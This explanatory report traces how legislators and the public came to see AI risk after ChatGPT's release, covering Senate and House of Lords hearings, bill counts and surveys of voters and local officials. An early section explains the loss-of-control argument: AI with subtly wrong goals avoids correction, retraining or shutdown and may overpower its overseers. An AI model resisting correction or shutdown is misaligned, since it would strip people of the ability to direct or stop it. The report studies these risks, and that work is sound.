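# How politicians' understanding of AI changed after ChatGPT, and why risk arguments became easier to communicate

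## Politicians and AI before ChatGPT

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. The program answers typed questions in fluent prose, and it gave politicians, their staff and their voters a general AI system they could try for themselves. Legislatures had by then been discussing AI for about six years. They had held hearings and published long reports, and the members who looked into warnings about uncontrollable machines mostly set them aside. Some of those members had studied the subject carefully. People often credit ChatGPT with ending this dismissal, but how much credit it deserves depends on what politicians knew and believed beforehand.

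### Language models and the arguments about risk

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers give it a passage, have it predict the next fragment of a word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely, repeating this an enormous number of times. To write, the finished model predicts one fragment, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Because the training text includes essays, translations and computer code, a model that predicts well enough can produce all of these. It also picks up human errors, as a witness told a UK Parliament committee. A chatbot is a large language model that a company offers to the public as a conversation, usually after further training on examples of helpful replies.

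A risk argument is a claim that AI could cause serious harm and that government should act on it. Many concern harms that people already suffer, such as biased hiring software, surveillance by facial recognition, or deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people). Others concern misuse by criminals or hostile states, who would use capable AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Neither kind requires the listener to believe anything strange about AI, only that it works badly or works well for the wrong person.

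Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Roughly, the argument is that this could happen if companies build systems that pursue goals for long periods without supervision, and if training leaves those systems with goals slightly different from the intended ones, in ways nobody can detect by inspection. Almost any goal would then give a system a reason to avoid correction, because it would achieve less of that goal once someone switched it off or retrained it. If the system were also more capable than the people in charge of it, it might succeed. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, describes such pathways as theoretical and their likelihood as uncertain.

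Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. Professor Phil Blunsom told peers, in evidence that UK Parliament published, that some versions of this risk rest on the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all mental tasks. People who try to explain these arguments often speak of inferential distance, the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. The distance is perhaps one step for a deepfake, but to accept the argument for extinction risk a listener must grant every supposition in the previous paragraph and more.

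### What legislators meant by AI

Six years to the day before ChatGPT was released, a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Cruz's office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first hearing in Congress solely on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) lists Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, among the witnesses. Brockman told the senators that OpenAI was a non-profit that aimed to build safe, advanced AI and spread the benefits to everyone.

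When OpenAI appeared before senators in 2016, its mission included the word "safe", but the discussion was framed around international competition, meaning that this aspect of AI was put first. Cruz stressed that the United States must remain the global leader while China invested, according to Route Fifty (2016), and Brockman asked the government to fund basic research. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) reported one clear message, that America would fall behind China, India and others without many more trained experts.

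Competition and jobs also dominated the work of the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal group that John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded in May 2017. According to the Office of Congressman John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, the group aimed to inform policymakers about the effects of AI and to ensure that Americans gained as much as possible from it. Delaney worried about workers' skills and military strategy. In Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*, he complained that the United States had no national AI strategy, unlike China, Japan and Canada. In December 2017 he and Olson joined three senators in proposing the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up an advisory committee on economic opportunities and impacts. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Cantwell,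 Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017), presented the bill as a way to promote the technology.

Congress went further on the military side. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In March 2021 the commissioners delivered a report of several hundred pages, in which they warned mainly that the country was unprepared to compete with China. By 2022 AI was no longer a rare subject on Capitol Hill. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 2022 survey of local politicians, also counts 88 AI-related bills in Congress that year.

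The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI mainly according to the purpose for which a provider intended its system. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to place heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For a chatbot, the main duty was to let people know that they were talking to a machine. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose systems, and its categories suited them poorly because a single model could write a poem, a legal letter and malicious code. The EU's lawmakers had to add provisions for such models later.

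*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) gives a wider view of what working politicians understood by AI. It reports an October 2020 survey of 690 local officials across the United States, which covered eleven uses of AI, including self-driving cars and surgery by autonomous machines. Net support (the share in favour minus the share against) was 45 points for planning for natural disasters and 20 points for surveillance of criminal suspects through facial recognition and other means. It was minus 27 for general monitoring of the population and minus 32 for decisions about prison sentences. The officials had clear opinions, which varied considerably by use, but the survey covered only tools for particular jobs and no general-purpose systems.

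The survey also gives an early clue about the effect of using AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each official's experience with AI from 0 to 3, and 40 percent scored 0. Each extra point was associated with more support for self-driving cars (0.235 on a five-point scale) and autonomous surgery (0.165). This fits poorly with the idea that hands-on use makes people receptive to warnings, but it doesn't refute it. A single survey can't show whether using AI led to approval or enthusiasts simply used it more. The 2020 score also counted subscriptions to Netflix or Pandora, which involve a very different kind of use from conversing with a chatbot.

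### How a legislator's office takes in information

Legislators vote on far more subjects than they can master, so they depend on staffers, the employees who research issues, meet outside groups and advise on positions. In the US Congress, a single staffer commonly handles several policy areas, so AI competes with dozens of other items for that person's time. Lobbyists fill the gap with briefings and often supply draft text for bills. Letters and calls from constituents show the office what voters care about. In committee hearings, a member typically has about five minutes to question the witnesses. These conditions favor issues with high salience, meaning prominence in people's minds compared with other issues, and legislators can usually postpone problems that no voters call about.

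The technology industry helped teach the caucus about AI. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) reported that an executive from IBM's Watson division attended its first briefing. The president of a technology trade association appeared beside Delaney when he spoke to reporters, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*. *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, from the Office of Congressman Pete Olson, gave the caucus's motto as "Educate then Legislate". Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) reported that in May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a subcommittee on technology, still acknowledged that Congress lacked the expertise to regulate AI. Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, had even enrolled in a master's degree in machine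 learning.

Committees with a long mandate can do much better than this. The House of Lords, whose members face no elections, appointed a select committee on AI in June 2017. Few legislators anywhere had prepared as thoroughly as this committee did. Over nine months, it gathered 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses. Its members visited the AI company DeepMind, met Cambridge academics who study the long-term risks of AI, and took a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of software that large language models are built from.

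### Why loss of control got a poor hearing

The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) is the best single record of how well-briefed politicians saw the risks of AI. Committee members acknowledged having discussed superintelligent machines, but described the real risks as "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They confined their inquiry to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because, they said, there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They were mainly concerned about data monopolies, prejudice in automated decisions, and jobs and skills, and gave some attention to criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. They thought AI-specific regulation was inappropriate for the time being.

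The peers took their view of general AI from a professor of computer science, so it would be wrong to put it down to ignorance. In 2018 nobody could have shown them a machine that held a sensible conversation on any topic. Even Lord Rees, an astronomer who had helped to found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, described AI as "still at the baby stage" in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). Advocates of the loss-of-control argument had to use reasoning alone to persuade politicians to worry about a kind of system that did not exist.

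Before ChatGPT, listeners pictured AI through films. When the House of Lords debated its AI committee's findings in November 2018, Lord Suri (2018) began with "The Terminator" and the "Avengers" films. Many AI researchers had told the committee that Hollywood and a sensational press had given the public an unduly negative view of AI. Some witnesses added that such images drew attention away from immediate threats and towards remote ones like superintelligence, and several feared a public revolt like the one against genetically modified crops. So the experts whom politicians met in those years were mostly reassuring. Politicians may have listened more readily in 2023, but the experts were also telling them something different.

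In Washington, the caucus also tried to reassure lawmakers about AI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". According to NPR's *Lawmakers* (2017), the caucus's co-chairs set out to counter such warnings and persuade colleagues that the technology was not evil. Writing in The Hill, Delaney disagreed with Musk's assessment but called it a challenge to lawmakers to start examining the subject seriously.

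In 2018, legislators could safely worry about AI, but worrying in the way Elon Musk did risked putting them outside the Overton window, the range of positions politicians can take in public without seeming absurd or extreme. When Lord Clement-Jones, the Lords committee's chairman, opened that year's debate, he assured the chamber that his committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", as Hansard's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018) records. He also rejected blind optimism and said that the risks could be avoided or mitigated.

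Some researchers did speak to politicians directly. In January 2021 Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave evidence to a Lords committee on national risk planning. "I am going to sound a bit like a doom-monger," he began, according to the House of Lords transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). The peers listened politely. His most useful testimony was about how the government assessed risk. He explained that British planners considered only risks in the immediate future and treated each one as an event that might happen to the country. The Ministry of Defence assessed new technologies when it bought them, under current conditions, without considering how they would interact with technologies 10 or 20 years later. This approach left out dangers that might grow over decades from systems not yet built, however strong the case for taking them seriously.

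In the same session, John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* told the peers that he had enjoyed playing with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and found its plausible text "quite phenomenal". The experience made him worry about disinformation, a direct misuse of such text, and he did not mention machines escaping control in that answer. This is only one journalist's account, but it suggests that using a fluent machine need not lead people to arguments about more distant risks.

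Advocates also had little to ask for. Legislators who accept that a problem is serious want a specific proposal, preferably a short draft bill. People who worked on AI governance at the time later recalled that the field had very few specific requests for governments, although they disagree about whether research or simply more attention changed that. One of them, who had tried to interest Washington in the subject in 2018, partly blamed his failure on social awkwardness, which he thought was common among his colleagues. These are later recollections from a small group, but they fit the public record, in which OpenAI's 2016 request to the Senate was for research money.

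### The release of ChatGPT

The technology behind ChatGPT existed before the product's release in November 2022. GPT-3 was already more than two years old, but OpenAI had offered it mainly to developers, and few legislators had any reason to seek it out. ChatGPT was free, and anyone with a browser could open an account, type a request and judge the answer without technical skill.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced within a week of ChatGPT's release that more than a million people had signed up. Analysts at the bank UBS later estimated from web traffic that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, and they knew of no consumer internet application that had grown faster. Even if the true number was much lower, many voters had now talked to the kind of machine that the peers had left out of their inquiry less than five years earlier.

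## How public awareness and concern changed after ChatGPT

Americans became much more worried about AI within months of ChatGPT's release, before most of them had tried it. Measuring this change requires a question that a pollster asked in much the same words before and after November 2022. Such questions are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time. The best ones come from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. The table below combines three of its series on American adults, from separate surveys.

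| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Heard or read "a lot" about AI | Ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 26% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 33% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 40% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 48% | 44% |

### The jump in concern

In a series of surveys, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In the second survey, from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38 percent were more concerned than excited, practically the same as in November 2021. Pew's 2021 wording was slightly different, so December 2022 is the better baseline. By the first week of August 2023 the figure was 52 percent, and it has hardly changed since. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28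 June 2026, 52 percent were again more concerned, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited.

The timing fits the idea that ChatGPT changed people's minds, but their own use of it probably explains only part of the change. In July 2023, just 18 percent of adults had ever used it. For use alone to produce the net 14-point rise in concern, more than three quarters of those users would have had to become mainly concerned within a few months. More likely, many people reacted to what they heard about ChatGPT or to the expert warnings that spring, though Pew's figures can't separate these two causes. Use more than doubled over the next three years, while overall concern stayed flat.

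Overall concern stayed flat, but the parties switched places. Before ChatGPT, 45 percent of Republicans were worried, compared with 31 percent of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that from 2023 to 2026 concern rose from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans. Concern changed most among liberal Democrats, rising from 45 to 63 percent. It fell 14 points among conservative Republicans and did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Since people in both parties could try the same chatbots, the reversal looks more like partisan sorting than a reaction to the technology.

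Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that most of the increase in concern among people over 30 came in the first two years of the series. Concern among adults under 30 kept rising and in 2026 reached a majority, 55 percent, for the first time. Gallup (2026) found a similar trend with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who believed that AI does more harm than good fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent, then rose to 36 percent and reached 47 percent in 2026.

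Other repeated survey questions also show opinion worsening recently, even though Pew's main series is level. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Pew's question about jobs over the next 20 years shows a smaller rise, from 64 percent expecting fewer jobs in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Pew's main series may be level partly because its question has only three answers, so someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times.

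### Awareness and use

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled, from 26 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in February 2026. The share who had heard or read at least a little had less room to grow, and rose from 85 to 96 percent. The latest survey covered 5,119 adults. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, but the share who had heard a lot had already reached 47 percent in 2025.

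Awareness of ChatGPT spread quickly. Pew Research Center (2025) asked how much people had heard about ChatGPT, described as an AI program used to create text. The share who had heard nothing at all fell from 42 percent in March 2023 to 20 percent by early 2025. In between, it was 27 percent in July 2023 and 34 percent in February 2024. People seldom forget a product this famous, so a shift of several points between two waves can evidently be noise. infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports Pew's finding that in March 2023 only 14 percent had used the program for entertainment, learning or work.

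*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, and 49 percent used some chatbot. Until 2025, Pew asked about ChatGPT alone, and only asked people who had heard of it. The 2026 question also covered rival products, so some of the latest rise in ChatGPT use, from 34 to 44 percent, may be due to the wording.

In 2026 Pew also asked people what technology comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including "The Terminator", the film Lord Suri opened his 2018 speech with. Pew had not asked this question before, so we can't tell how much the answers have changed. Still, someone explaining AI risk to a voter today can usually start from a product the voter knows.

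### Fear of extinction

Concern about AI in daily life covers everything from privacy to homework, so it doesn't reliably measure concern about extinction. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans about extinction directly, with a question on how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. Among 1,989 adults asked on 20 November 2023, 18 percent chose the first answer and 25 percent the second, presumably "very" and "somewhat" concerned, for a total of 43 percent (YouGov, 2023). The figure may have been lower a year later. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 percent from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults with nearly identical wording, though that survey may not belong to the same series. YouGov then recorded an increase after March 2025.

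The increase is mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The comparison starts in 2023, so it can't show what people thought before ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT's release had been the main cause of this fear, one would expect concern to have risen soon afterwards in both groups, and conservatives' concern has barely changed in three years.

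It is also unclear whether people who tell YouGov they are concerned think extinction is likely, or think it improbable but terrible. Polls tend to find fewer people who call extinction likely than who say they are concerned about it. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults on 14 April 2023 to replicate and extend an earlier YouGov poll. It estimated that 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. About 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI. When YouGov asked about likelihood without a time limit, 44 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent thought so of nuclear weapons and 67 percent of world war.

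In September 2026, several pollsters asked about AI's threat to human survival while the subject was receiving heavy publicity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and his post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The research firm Public First then polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

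These are the newest figures, but they come from different questions and none extends YouGov's series. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Even in that month, more worried about people using AI to harm others.

Evidence from Britain is much thinner. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry there after a week of public warnings. But an earlier overview, *What does the public think about AI* by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, found mixed evidence on whether people felt more positive or negative about AI and how this was changing. Results for both the US and the UK varied between surveys. Britain may not have seen a jump on the scale of the American one in 2023.

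### Worried, but about other things first

People can know and worry about AI but still vote on other issues, such as food prices. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

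There is no comparable figure from before ChatGPT for the 6 percent, but even if the share started at zero, it would have grown by only 6 points. By comparison, from 2022 to 2026 the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew by 22 points, and the share who were more concerned than excited grew by 14. ChatGPT may well have made AI familiar and worrying without making it a high priority for voters. The voter poll was taken before the publicity of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

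Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Data centers are easier to see. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job losses. Axios also noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

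### How opinion reaches politicians

Letters and calls are the most direct way for public concern to reach legislators. Staffers usually sort them by subject and tell the legislator which subjects are growing. These counts reflect how many people care enough to write or call, which can differ greatly from how many would tell a pollster they are concerned. An issue that half the public worries about but few people rank highly may produce little mail, unless an advocacy group organizes a campaign. Then a small minority can produce a large volume.

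Press coverage can give an issue more weight than constituent mail does. When Politico published its September poll, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported the result alongside Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" and Senator Bernie Sanders's attack on Congress. Readers, including other legislators' staff, therefore saw the number presented as support for a demand. The 63 percent in the headline includes the 26 percent who saw only a moderate risk.

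Campaigns and advocacy groups also commission polls, often to find out which arguments work. In 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety policies. In the first round, it presented warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks (Engagious, 2026). This argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The policies did much better than the argument, and respondents supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

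The wording of the policies Engagious tested helps to explain their support. One policy was that companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. In this wording, the crisis is a given, the switch works and no drawbacks are mentioned. Respondents aren't told who would decide to use the switch, whether hospitals or banks would lose services they depend on, or whether such a switch is technically feasible. As worded, opposing the policy means opposing the power to stop a disaster. This suited Engagious, which was looking for persuasive messages, but a sponsor who uses the result to tell a senator that voters back the policy is partly reporting the appeal of the phrase. How many points the phrase adds is unknown, because finding out would require a test in which other respondents read a neutral version. People who didn't fear catastrophe also supported the policies, so their support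 isn't evidence that they accept the risk argument behind them.

Independent pollsters can produce the same effect. In the spring of 2023, 69 percent of Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov had told them that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause and citing profound risks to society and humanity. In Politico's 2026 poll, where respondents could choose between a pause and continued development, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose continued development. The two questions also differ in date and in what they would pause, so wording can't account for the whole gap, but support was lower in 2026 even though the public was more alarmed by then.

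Some support for regulation remains when people consider its possible drawbacks. Most respondents in the CBS survey thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. Very few wanted to stop it completely, and more wanted government to restrict AI than to promote it. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored independent safety standards for AI companies. However, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, and that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans.

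## What surveys and legislative records show about politicians

Politicians can spend more time on AI without learning much about it, and they can come to favor regulation without changing their minds about what AI will do. It therefore helps to divide their understanding into attention, attitude and knowledge. Attention is how often legislators take up AI in bills and debates. Attitude is what effects they expect from AI and what they want government to do about it. Knowledge is what they know, or feel they know, about the technology.

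In the first year after ChatGPT's release, politicians' attention to AI rose steeply, and so did their support for regulating it. The evidence on their knowledge of AI is much weaker and gives little sign that it improved. Most of the evidence on all three comes from the United States, and the best survey covers local officials, not national legislators.

### Bills and debates

Members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index cited by Hatz and colleagues. The increase was steeper in state legislatures. The software trade group BSA counted 191 state AI bills in 2023, 440 percent more than the year before, which implies about 35 in 2022.

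Research by Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, points to a similar starting level. In *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast interview, he says that he and his co-authors identified 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, or about 36 a year. The figure for Congress in 2023 is also 181, by coincidence. State legislators therefore introduced roughly as many AI bills in 2023 as in the previous five years combined, although the two counts come from different lists.

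Bill counts are an imperfect measure of attention because introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never become law. Some new bills may be older proposals whose sponsors added the words "artificial intelligence" once the subject became fashionable. Passing a law takes more effort, and only 14 of the 191 state bills became law in 2023.

Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, gives higher figures for state laws. Its *Policy and Governance* (2025) reports one state AI law in 2016, 49 by 2023 and 131 a year later. These could be yearly figures or running totals, but either way the states passed at least 82 AI laws in 2024. *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that state legislatures then passed a record number of AI bills, while federal policy shifted toward deregulation.

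A count of laws also doesn't show how much each one matters. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) covers the G20, a group of large economies. Its compilers search legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", analyze the texts partly with AI and check the results by hand. They count each enacted law once, however many of its provisions concern AI. The EU's AI Act, which has more than a hundred articles, would therefore count the same as a one-page law on deepfakes.

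Records of legislative proceedings are more useful for measuring attention to AI outside the United States. Stanford HAI found 1,557 mentions of AI across 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21.3 percent. The 2024 figure was more than nine times the 2016 level, though some of that growth may have come before ChatGPT. The 2024 total averages about 25 mentions per country, which is so few for a year of debates that the researchers presumably counted each document or sitting once, however often speakers used the term. The total also doesn't show whether many legislatures discussed AI or a few discussed it constantly.

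Much of this attention went to fairly ordinary policy questions, which legislators could address without accepting an argument about loss of control. Some state laws passed in 2023 dealt with police use of AI (in Arizona, Minnesota and Texas), while others dealt with automated profiling of consumers or deepfakes in political advertising. According to the Niskanen Center interview, Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan found that AI bills in Congress clustered around innovation and security, data governance and healthcare.

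The interviewer, Matt Grossmann, said that public debate about AI sometimes turned to human extinction or mass unemployment, and asked Parinandi whether legislators were treating AI as a normal policy problem or as a massive risk. Parinandi thought they were treating it as "a fairly normal policy problem". He attributed this to the influence of large companies, which saw AI as an opportunity for profit, and said that conversations about social upheaval had been "pushed to the side". His data stop in 2022, so his view of 2025 is an informed judgment, but it fits the subjects of the bills.

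### Support for regulation among local officials

Few of the local officials who run counties, towns and townships will ever vote on a national AI law, but they do influence state law. Hatz and colleagues mention that Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape legislation in Washington state. They surveyed local officials with identical questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The first wave ran from 1 April to 29 May 2022, so the questions could not have been designed around ChatGPT, and the second ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023.

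CivicPulse, the non-profit that also ran Horowitz and Kahn's 2020 survey, drew random samples of officials from places with more than 1,000 residents. It obtained 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. These were separate samples, so the survey can show how opinion among local officials changed overall but not whether any individual official changed their mind.

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
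|---|---|---|
| Agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Agreement that government should regulate AI rose by 18 points. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about six points. Party mix can't explain the rise either, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican (59 percent, up from 55), which should have lowered agreement. Respondents may differ from people who didn't answer, and the samples lean slightly toward larger, more Democratic and better educated places. But these biases would distort the trend only if they had changed a lot in a year.

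Hatz and colleagues also estimated the change with a regression, a statistical model that separates the effect of the year from those of party, age, education and the kind of district. They scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Among Democrats, support for regulation rose by an estimated 0.374 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.178 to 0.569. The figure applies to Democrats because the model allows the change to differ by party and codes Democrats as 0.

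In the raw percentages, support for regulation rose much more among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16, and in 2023 a majority of Republican officials favored regulation. The difference between the two parties' changes was not statistically significant in the regression, so the narrowing is less certain than the overall rise. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences in those months, and the second survey wave coincided with prominent warnings from experts.

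Hatz and colleagues also asked respondents to rate fifteen specific policies and found no significant change in support for any of them. With both waves combined, 80 percent favored stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. A majority also wanted bias audits of AI used in hiring, and most opposed a universal basic income.

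The new support may have come from officials who favored regulation in general but had not yet decided what it should contain. A moderate rise in support for one policy could also easily have gone undetected. To keep the survey short, CivicPulse showed each person only five of the fifteen policies, which left about 170 answers per policy in each wave.

### Did officials come to expect worse effects?

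Local officials' views of AI became much more negative. In 2022 they split almost evenly on whether its effect on the United States would be positive or negative by 2100. A year later, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one. These results come from the January 2025 preprint by Hatz and colleagues. The October 2025 version in the journal PLOS ONE covers this question in a supplement, because the question was also used to measure the outcome of an experiment. What the experimental groups had read may have influenced the results in either year, but it probably doesn't explain such a large change.

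The survey also covered the same officials' expectations about seventeen specific effects of AI, from jobs and mental health to the probability of war between great powers. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant difference between 2022 and 2023 on any of them, and concluded that expectations did not appear to have shifted after ChatGPT's launch. It is hard to see how officials could become so much more negative about AI as a whole without expecting any particular effect to get worse.

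Part of the explanation is how the researchers handled "I don't know" answers. Across both waves, 20 percent of respondents gave this answer about inequality, 22 percent about the US economy and 26 percent about international conflicts. A regression needs a number for every answer, and there are two reasonable ways to assign one to "I don't know".

In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues scored "I don't know" as 0, the midpoint of the scale, so an official who doesn't know how AI will affect jobs counts the same as one who expects no effect. If many people answer "I don't know", this scoring makes changes look smaller. For example, if 20 percent give that answer in both years and the average among everyone else drops from 0 to −0.4, the overall average drops by only 0.32.

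Hatz and colleagues also tried treating "I don't know" as a missing answer and filling it in with an estimate, a method called imputation. For each missing answer, the software finds people whose other answers and characteristics predict a similar response, and copies the answer that one of them gave. The researchers produced 120 completed versions of the data because any single set of guesses could be misleading. The method assumes that someone who says "I don't know" has a leaning similar to those of comparable officials who did answer, so it invents opinions for people who have none.

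The table shows the estimated change from 2022 to 2023 under each treatment. A negative number means officials became less hopeful about jobs, quality of life, the economy or democracy. For misinformation, a positive number means they expected more of it.

| Expected effect of AI on | "Don't know" scored as neutral | "Don't know" imputed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | −0.311 | −0.387* |
| Quality of life | −0.274 | −0.392* |
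| US economy | −0.269 | −0.381* |
| Strength of US democracy | −0.281 | −0.338* |
| Misinformation | +0.298 | +0.348* |

*Significant after correction for the number of tests.*

All ten estimates point to worse expectations in 2023. Each would count as significant on its own, since the 95 percent intervals exclude zero in both columns. But Hatz and colleagues tested many coefficients at once, and in a large batch of tests some will look significant by chance. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence to limit the share of false findings among significant results. Only the imputed estimates, not the neutral ones, remain significant after this correction. Across the whole study, imputation raised the number of significant coefficients from 33 to 54, and all of the original 33 remained significant.

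The changes in the second column are about as large as the rise in support for regulation (0.374), which was significant under both treatments. Expectations may therefore have changed roughly as much as support for regulation did. Their intervals are wider because fewer people answered each question. CivicPulse asked everyone about regulation but showed each person only some of the questions about particular effects: three of six in one set, three of five in another and four of six in a third.

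So the main analysis is weak evidence that expectations stayed the same. Given the more pessimistic answers to the question about 2100, officials more likely came to expect somewhat worse effects from AI, at least on these five subjects. The size of the change is harder to judge because Hatz and colleagues write that their questions about effects beyond the local community had no "I don't know" option, yet report that 22 to 26 percent gave this answer to three of those questions. It is unclear how many answers about the economy and democracy the two treatments affected.

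None of the seventeen survey questions mentioned loss of control or extinction, so even if officials did become more pessimistic, the results don't show that they accepted the arguments about either. With both waves combined, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected it to increase misinformation, harms that take little reasoning to foresee. The most drastic outcome in the survey was great-power war, which 56 percent thought AI would make more likely. Many of the rest said they didn't know.

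### What officials know

Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Across both survey waves, 54 percent said they would not. 34 percent thought their local government was likely to face such decisions in the next few years, and 57 percent thought it unlikely, so most had no pressing reason to study the subject.

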